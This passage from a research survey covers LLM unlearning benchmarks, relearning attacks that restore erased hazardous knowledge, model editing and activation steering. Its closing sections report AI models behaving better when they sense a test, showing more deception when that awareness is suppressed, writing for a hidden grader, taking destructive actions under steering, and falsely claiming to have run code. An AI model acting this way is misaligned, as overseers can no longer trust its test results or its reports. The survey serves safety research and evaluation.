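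Researchers mostly compare these methods on three public tests. TOFU uses 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% (the forget set). Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining, and training a comparison model that never saw the forget set takes little compute.

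TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the comparison model respond differently to the forgotten questions. A high score means the test found no clear difference. This test is about as close as any benchmark comes to the retraining standard. But a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference, so it doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten. A separate score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors.

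MUSE tests unlearning methods on real text from the Harry Potter books and news articles. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. It also measures how much other knowledge the model keeps, and how well the method works with larger forget sets and successive deletion requests.

WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models, has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Researchers usually report a model's WMDP score alongside its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to show what else the model has lost.

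A model that scores near 25% on WMDP after unlearning, the level of random guessing, may still have the targeted facts in its weights. Always choosing the longest answer scores much higher than that in biology, so unlearning that lowers a model's score to chance has probably disrupted its ability to handle such questions at all. To find out whether the facts remain, researchers have had to retrain the model a little and test it again.

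### Erased facts that came back

In 2024 Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a method has truly removed the date from a model, the finished weights should be no different, on average, in that alternative world. In the notation of information theory,

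I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is the mutual information, meaning how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with a relearning test. They collected independent facts, such as the years of unrelated 20th-century events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model for six passes on 628 questions covering four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing when one event happened shouldn't help the model date another, so correct answers on the held-out questions had to come from knowledge that unlearning had left behind.

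Retraining restored most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The researchers tested three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers) on three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model retrained in the same way. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right and "recover" 42%. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining mostly restored the event dates.

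In one exception, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. If so, TOFU, which also uses facts from fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

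In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary safety training that taught the same 7-billion-parameter model to refuse dangerous questions. They then retrained each version on just ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the erased material.

| Protection | WMDP biology score | After retraining on ten harmless examples |
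|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Safety training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

All three protected models recovered fully with 1,000 harmless examples. RMU, the leading method at the time, was the easiest to undo. Łucki and colleagues could also restore the RMU model's score to 64.7% by altering its activations as it ran, without changing its weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. NPO was slightly harder to undo, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points.

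Because of these results, a low score on the forget set is no longer enough to claim removal. Researchers now also need to run a relearning test, and these tests vary greatly in how much retraining they allow.

### Whether newer methods hold

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why the older methods fail. A model's activations are long lists of numbers, but most of their variation lies along a few directions, which many different texts share. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes the model along these dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change there. With a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k:

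recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ_k²·T).

σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose that c·σ_k²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, so that retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that most of the forgetting happens along the minor ones.

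They ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B and used a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. One of their starting points, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values. Another existing technique, CIR, removes dominant directions from each update to the weights. These are the results for biology:

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | MMLU |
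|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and the new technique | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last combination stayed close to chance after retraining and lost almost no general knowledge, which none of the methods from 2024 managed. On cybersecurity, retraining raised its score from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 28.7% to 54.6% for RMU. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in biology. The further gain in the last row is small and could be partly noise, since Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their own test at up to 5.5 points. The technique also helped on two other models of similar size.

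This is the best evidence so far that changing a trained model can make knowledge hard to recover, but it covers only one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues haven't tested whether jailbreaks or quantization bring the knowledge back, and quantization brought back the refusals in Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek model.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a different explanation for the failures, in which NPO leaves the model at a point where small changes to the weights are enough to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware training is meant to fix this by finding weights at which the forgetting survives such changes. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped only inconsistently and often weakened the model's other abilities somewhat.

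*BLADE* (August 2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on TOFU for forgetting and retention combined, with 1% of the questions to forget. The earlier methods NPO and RMU scored 0.64 and 0.43. BLADE's performance still declined after a single pass of retraining on the forget set. *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) reports that adding its technique, update-matched unlearning, to existing methods reduces recovery of the forgotten material on WMDP and MUSE, whether the retraining uses that material or ordinary harmless instructions.

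Whether unlearning survives retraining depends heavily on the data used and the number of steps. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found on the TOFU benchmark that a model can appear robust when retrained on only the retain set, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the forget set is included. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every method the same light test of five passes over 50 documents, or about 60 training steps. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, so its results can rank methods but can't show that any of them is safe. For comparison, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted 10,000 steps.

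### Distilling into a fresh network

Retraining can revive knowledge because unlearning starts from weights that already contain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that this can happen even when a model's outputs suggest that unlearning worked perfectly. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable in both languages. When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

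An auditor who compared only the outputs of these two models would have concluded that the Korean was gone. So matching the behavior of a model that never saw the data, which is the aim of much unlearning research, doesn't ensure removal.

The researchers also trained a third network to imitate the English-only model, this time starting from random weights. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggested a practical method. First apply an ordinary unlearning method, which suppresses the unwanted skill, then train a fresh network on the outputs of the suppressed model. The fresh network learns only from what the suppressed model still produces, so the hidden skill mostly doesn't carry over. (Companies often use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their models.)

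The result of distillation depends on how well the unlearning before it works. In an experiment where the model was supposed to forget multiplication and division, RMU considerably damaged addition and subtraction and left some multiplication ability behind. The network distilled from the RMU-trained model was also less robust than the other distilled networks. Training the model to spread its predictions evenly on text it should forget gave a much better starting point for distillation.

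Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. They damage the suppressed model and then repair it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N.

θ_suppressed is the set of weights after unlearning, N is random noise, and β sets how strong the noise is. (This β has nothing to do with NPO's.) α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to destroy. More damage makes the skill harder to relearn but costs more to repair. At the strongest settings, the repaired models were about as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. Sharpness-aware training and other methods designed to resist relearning did noticeably worse after 500 steps of retraining.

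The method needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to check all of it. Lee and colleagues consider this a major advantage because they think labeling everything is often infeasible. The advantage looks smaller now, since EleutherAI's filter added less than 1% to the cost of training. The main saving over filtering the data and retraining from scratch is therefore 20% to 40% of the compute, so a company would still pay for most of a new training run.

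The results on WMDP were also weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Recovering the removed knowledge by retraining became harder, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5 points on average, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to how little distillation they could run, which used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used for pretraining. They may be right, but nobody has published a test at a larger scale. The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distill a model, because unlearning beforehand adds little cost.

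### Replaying the training run

A company that wants to delete specific records rather than a skill can in principle do so exactly. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe an early approach called SISA, which divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the results. To delete a record, the company retrains only the models trained on it. Lizzo and Heck consider this rarely practical for large language models because it would require a special training setup and much more storage.

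*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that uses a single model. During training, the company records which examples go into each batch, the random seeds and the size of each update, and saves copies of the model. To delete some examples, it returns to the last copy saved before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the training, replacing them in their batches with filler text that has no effect on the weights.

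In the largest test, Abdullah X trained an open model with 2.8 billion parameters on 20,256 further text records, then deleted a random 5% of them. All 2,775,208,960 parameters in the resulting model were identical to those from a separate run that left out the deleted records. This result is much stronger than any from approximate unlearning, and it requires no judgment about what counts as forgotten.

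It was not cheap, however. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. Records are usually scattered through the training data, and the replay has to start before the earliest one. If m deleted records are at random positions, the expected share of training to repeat is about

m / (m + 1).

That means repeating half the training to remove one record and 95% to remove 20. A company could handle removal requests in batches, but it would then in effect be retraining the model on a schedule.

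The method also can't help with existing models, because the company must have kept the record from the start. The experiments used a single processor, which can be made to repeat every calculation exactly. Reproducing a run across thousands of processors would be much harder, and Abdullah X doesn't claim to have done it.

A company that promises exact deletion has to specify which model it means, because training without the deleted data could have produced more than one. Abdullah X found that removing the deleted records and repacking the rest into new batches produced different weights, although the remaining data was the same.

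Even a perfect deletion can fail TOFU, a standard test, if the comparison model doesn't match. Abdullah X deleted 400 TOFU questions from a recorded run in this way and got a forget quality of about 0.00000004, a clear failure. But the official comparison model came from a different training run, and the model may not have learned the answers very well before the deletion, so Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting from the score.

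### Why the order of training matters

Differences between training runs cause a more general problem for approximate methods. Companies train models in stages, and two models can go through the same stages in different orders. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether one local unlearning method could make both models match the same retrained model. They call a method local if it uses only the forget set to decide how to change the weights, as gradient ascent and NPO do in their basic forms.

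They proved that it can't in general, for gradient ascent on a simple type of model called linear regression. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. After t steps, the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ₀, where M = (2η/k)·XᵀX.

X is a table of the k forget examples, Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, η is the step size, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Gradient ascent moves a model further the larger its error already is, so each step increases any difference between the two models on the forget examples. If the difference grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps, so at most one of the models can then be close to the retrained one.

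The gap between the models keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed difference between their retrained versions, so giving each model its own retrained version, with the stages in the same order, helps only for a while. A more serious objection to the theorem is that gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough, so the theorem matters in practice only if the models diverge early.

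Experiments on language models suggest that the order of training stages changes the effects of unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied when the refusal stage came, then used gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO to make the models forget the refusals. Models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps. The effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

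Models almost always unlearned refusals most slowly when refusal training had come last. In one 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when that training had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Training order also affected how deep the forgetting went. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then had it unlearn one. The other wording survived in four of the six training orders they tried.

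The result means that someone who downloads a model without knowing its training history can't rely on a local method to produce the model that retraining would have. It doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, such as RMU and gradient difference, or methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as Abdullah X's replay and selective gradient masking.

### Separating harmful from harmless uses

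Most knowledge that can be used for harm also has good uses, and the standard tests barely measure whether an unlearning method can block the harmful uses and keep the good ones. WMDP tests whether dangerous answers are gone, and MMLU tests general knowledge. A method could do well on both and still make a model useless for teaching employees to recognize phishing emails, for example.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests unlearning methods on 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 subjects, including cybersecurity, disinformation and encryption. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless use of the same subject. The researchers fine-tuned models on both, then applied unlearning methods to the harmful half. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 1. The separation score is the average helpfulness of answers to harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of answers to harmful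 ones.

| Llama-3.1-8B after different training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Simplified NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also removed most of the helpful ones. RMU did best of the unlearning methods but reached only half the separation of a model that was never trained on the harmful examples. Training a model to refuse the harmful questions beat every unlearning method. However, this comparison favors refusal training because the test questions closely resembled the training ones, and the test didn't check whether the model still had the knowledge.

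RMU improved with size in the Qwen family of models, where its separation rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. The gap may therefore narrow in larger models, but Kale and Harris didn't train a harmless-only version at 32 billion parameters for comparison. How well a method worked also depended on the subject, in ways that are hard to predict. Automation was among the easiest subjects to separate in the smallest Qwen model for three of the four methods tested, but among the hardest in Llama for all four.

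GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers in the pairs and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method might separate them partly by style. Kale and Harris also left out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism. The models learned the harmful material through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that such material may be easier to erase than what a model learns in pretraining. The scores may therefore overstate how well these methods remove the knowledge that companies worry about most.

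## How do published editing and steering methods work, and what do they break?

Model editing is more direct than most unlearning because it calculates new values for the weights thought to store a particular fact. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it runs. Either method could in principle correct one falsehood or reduce one unwanted behavior without further training, but in practice both often cause unintended changes.

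### Where a model looks up a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one of the original activations. If the model then answered "Seattle" again, that activation probably carried the fact.

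Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers had the largest effect at that position. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

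### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

ROME treats one matrix of weights in such a layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying it by W gives the value, Wk, another list of numbers that represents what the model knows about the subject. (This view isn't specific to the usual transformer design. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a different kind of network.)

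To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an engineer first needs its key. The engineer runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random snippets of text and averages the numbers that reach W. This average is k\*. The next step is to search for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Neither step changes the weights. The last step does, with a formula that makes W return v\* for k\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

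Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C records which directions keys usually lie in, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse turns the change away from directions that many other subjects share. It follows from the formula that the output for any other key k moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) · s(k), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

For the Space Needle, s is 1, so the output becomes exactly v\*. For a subject with s = 0, the output doesn't change. If the key for another Seattle landmark had s = 0.1, the output for that landmark would get a tenth of the same shift toward Paris.

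Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 deliberately false facts. After each edit, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. It did in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the correct answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted every fact, but the correct answer for similar subjects then remained more probable only 40.4% of the time.

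These are impressive results for a single calculated change, but an edit can make an answer more probable than its rival without the model ever generating it. Edits can also produce false claims beyond the changed fact. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither claim was in the edit, and the researchers warn that edited models will make up details like these to fit a new fact.

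Edits also work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An edit that corrected what ChatGPT said about Brian Hood might therefore not change its answers about the mayor of Hepburn Shire. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain a product.

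### Editing many facts

MEMIT, a follow-up from the same group, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several middle layers. Let K₀ be a table of keys for existing knowledge, K₁ the keys for the facts to edit, and V₁ their new values. In each layer, MEMIT looks for the change to the weights, Δ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖².

The first term measures how far the edits are from taking full effect, and the second measures how much they disturb everything else. λ sets the balance between them.

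*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to avoid having to strike that balance. It multiplies the change by a matrix, P, that removes every direction the existing keys use, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In theory, the existing knowledge doesn't change. But suppose each key has three numbers, the third is 0 in every existing key, and the key for the new fact is (1, 0, 0.2). The edit can use only the third number, which is just 0.2 in the new key, so the weights attached to it have to change by five times the difference between the old and new values. If a text the engineers didn't sample has a key with a large third number, the edit would change its value much more than intended. In a real model, few directions are completely unused, so the method has to treat nearly unused ones as free.

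### The difference that realistic testing makes

Edits succeed about 96% of the time on the tests that editing papers normally use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models could answer ordinary questions. They collected 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, found the ones Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong, and used six editing methods to correct its answers one at a time. On average, the edited model answered only 38.5% of these questions correctly.

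The main problem was how researchers had scored the answers. In the usual test, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens even if the model got them wrong, cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for each matching token. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right if the earlier ones are right. Its average score on the usual test is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only about 66% of the time.

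Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE keeps edits in a separate memory attached to the model.

| Test (each row keeps the changes above it) | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
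| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The largest drop for all four methods came from letting the model end its own answers. An edited model might give the right name and then repeat it over and over, or follow a correct answer with something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these failures, such as needless repetition, are less serious because a company could fix them elsewhere in the system. But even without the last row, ROME failed on more than a fifth of the questions.

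A company would also receive corrections continually, which is harder to handle than editing one fact in a fresh copy of the model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate across methods and models fell to about 9%. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but the models it edited scored no more than about 20% on unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, did not damage unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded.

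The formula for ROME suggests one reason the damage builds up. Suppose each edit gives an unrelated subject 5% of a full push, in a random direction. One such push may not matter, but after 1,000 edits the pushes would typically add up to about 1.6 times a full edit (0.05 × √1,000), easily enough to change the model's answer about that subject. Later edits can disturb earlier ones in the same way. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well at first but deteriorated sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches worked less well from the start.

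A company could instead keep a clean copy of the model and reapply all its corrections together each time. This suits MEMIT, which worked best with all edits in a single batch, but no method reached 30% after 1,000 edits at any batch size tested. Yang and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and didn't test AlphaEdit, which is designed to prevent this kind of damage.

### Edited facts in models that reason

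An edit is not much use if the model applies it only when asked directly about the edited fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that recent methods can reliably change a single fact but often fail when a question takes several steps. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might give that location when asked, but still name an American state when asked which region to visit to see it. The paper proposes tracing the paths through the network that carry a fact in multi-step questions and changing only the weights along those paths.

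This problem matters more in models that write out their reasoning before answering, as most leading models now do. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested editing methods on such models and found that an edit could produce the right next token and still fail. The model often returned to the old fact as it reasoned. In other cases it kept the new fact and made up a plausible explanation for it, much as GPT-2 XL had with Pierre Curie. The paper also found that AlphaEdit did poorly at preserving unrelated facts and at carrying new facts into reasoning. It suggests that AlphaEdit may be more useful as an efficient general fine-tuning method than for changing particular facts.

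The old fact can return after an edit, which suggests that these edits suppress knowledge more than they remove it. ROME changes the value that one layer returns for one key, so the old fact may survive in other layers or in stored information about related subjects. It could then reappear at any of the many steps in a long chain of reasoning.

*CRANE* (2026) examined models that reason about images as well as text. These models can reach the edited answer through reasoning that is unrelated to the edit or has broken down. The paper argues that researchers had missed these failures because the standard tests don't check the reasoning. It proposes storing new facts outside the model and retrieving them when they are relevant, without changing the weights for each edit. This avoids the damage from editing, but leaves the old fact in the model.

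Research on editing still relies heavily on old models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses GPT-2 Large to analyze why edits fail. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other methods to moral judgments instead of facts, mainly in GPT-2 XL, with a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7b. The results from reasoning models give little reason to expect editing to work better on leading closed models. That remains possible, since nobody outside the companies can run these methods on those models' weights.

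### Steering a model as it runs

Steering is simpler to apply because it needs no theory of where a fact is stored. An engineer collects two sets of examples that differ mainly in one trait, such as flattering and frank replies to the same questions. The engineer runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it).

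This difference is the steering vector. While the model runs, the engineer adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + α · v.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Setting α to zero immediately restores the original model, which is an advantage over any change to the weights.

A steering strength that corrects the most flattering replies can be too much for the rest. Suppose activations have only two numbers. Flattering replies average (3, 1) and frank ones (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). Setting α = −1 moves a flattering reply from (3, 1) to (1, 1), the average for frank replies, but it also moves an already frank reply to (−1, 1). With α = −4, the flattering reply ends up at (−5, 1), which may be unlike anything the later layers processed in training, and the text is likely to deteriorate.

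A real steering vector also contains whatever else differed between the two sets of examples. If the flattering replies were also longer, subtracting the vector will tend to make replies shorter.

### Anthropic's experiment with social bias

Engineers can also take steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to talk about the bridge.

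Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether the same approach could reduce social bias. The researchers varied the strength of 29 features related to bias and measured the effects on bias and general ability. In a middle range of strengths, steering changed the model's answers without much loss of ability, but ability suffered outside that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows what the model wrote at different strengths. When asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" with no steering, the model offered several endings, some with a female nurse and some with a male one.

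Steering a feature often affected more than its label suggested. *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary of the study, describes these off-target effects, but it also reports that one feature associated with neutrality reduced bias in nine social dimensions without making the text worse. A feature's label describes the text that activates it, so an engineer can't use the label to predict everything the model will do when the feature is stronger than usual.

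Other tests of feature steering were less encouraging. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The steered model refused more harmless requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. It refused none of the recall and reasoning questions, so the lower scores came from worse answers. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that features could help show when a model was relying on a patient's race, but that steering those features to reduce the bias was of "marginal utility" in realistic clinical tasks.

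### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

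Subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. A company that only wants to monitor the trait can measure how far the activations lie along the vector, without changing them. The textbook also describes later work that combined vectors for several traits, using ten in all, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard personality test.

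The vectors are probably more useful before and during training. To check a dataset, the researchers compared the model's activations for each training response with those for its own response to the same prompt. If the training response lies much further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own, it is likely to make the model more sycophantic, even if it looks harmless to a person. In a large collection of real conversations, romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy. This check could catch some examples that get past an ordinary content screen. But it scores examples individually, so it might miss a case like Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, where the trait appeared only after they added clean data.

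The researchers also steered models toward the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. This works on the same principle as inoculation prompting, except that a vector, rather than an instruction, supplies the trait. In the original experiments, on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this limited the unwanted changes and harmed general ability less than subtracting the vector afterward. Engineers stop adding the vector before anyone uses the model, so users never talk to a model with altered activations, which is a clear advantage over steering a finished product.

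### Steering as a test before release

The best-documented use of steering inside a company is in testing. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only for that reason would seem safer than it is. To check for this, Anthropic can build steering vectors from contrasting examples and use them to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. It then repeats the tests to see whether the model's behavior gets worse.

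Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes such experiments on scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave and on longer conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic found that suppressing test awareness increased deception and important omissions slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, than in earlier models, but still described the effect as modest.

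Such results are hard to interpret because steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to the steering target. If a model becomes more deceptive when researchers suppress its awareness of a test, it may have behaved better before because it recognized the test, or the steering vector may have disrupted its judgment. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations. If the random vectors have no effect, general disruption is much less likely, but the original vector may still contain something besides test awareness.

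Anthropic has also used steering to study other causes of bad behavior. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model toward positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 grew more likely during training to treat a task as something a hidden grader would score. Steering against this tendency changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, which suggests that it had been writing partly for the grader.

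Steering is better suited to testing than to everyday use, because side effects that would annoy customers are tolerable in an experiment. Anthropic did consider steering for a public product. Willison (2026) quotes the company's original plan to include steering vectors among the hidden safeguards in Fable 5.

More recently, Anthropic has focused more on reading activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that trains two copies of a model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information, but nothing directly requires it to be true. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the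 model appeared to know it was being tested but didn't say so.

Anthropic used the same technique on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1. In one coding session, the model could not run programs but reported that its second strategy had won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". The section of the September 2026 system card on the model's internal activity includes such descriptions but no steering experiments.

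Reading activations can show that a model is aware of a test, but not how it would behave without that awareness. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the model's system card for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Steering experiments like those Anthropic ran on earlier models could provide at least a rough answer.

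## Do the published methods beat a prompt or a filter in direct comparison?

The published methods do not reliably beat a prompt or a filter. On ordinary questions, a prompt or a filter often does as well as unlearning or steering, and sometimes better. The published methods are more useful when a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its instructions, or when someone has the model's weights. Few studies have compared both kinds of method on the same test, and none of those described here did so on a leading commercial model.

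### Simple guardrails against unlearning

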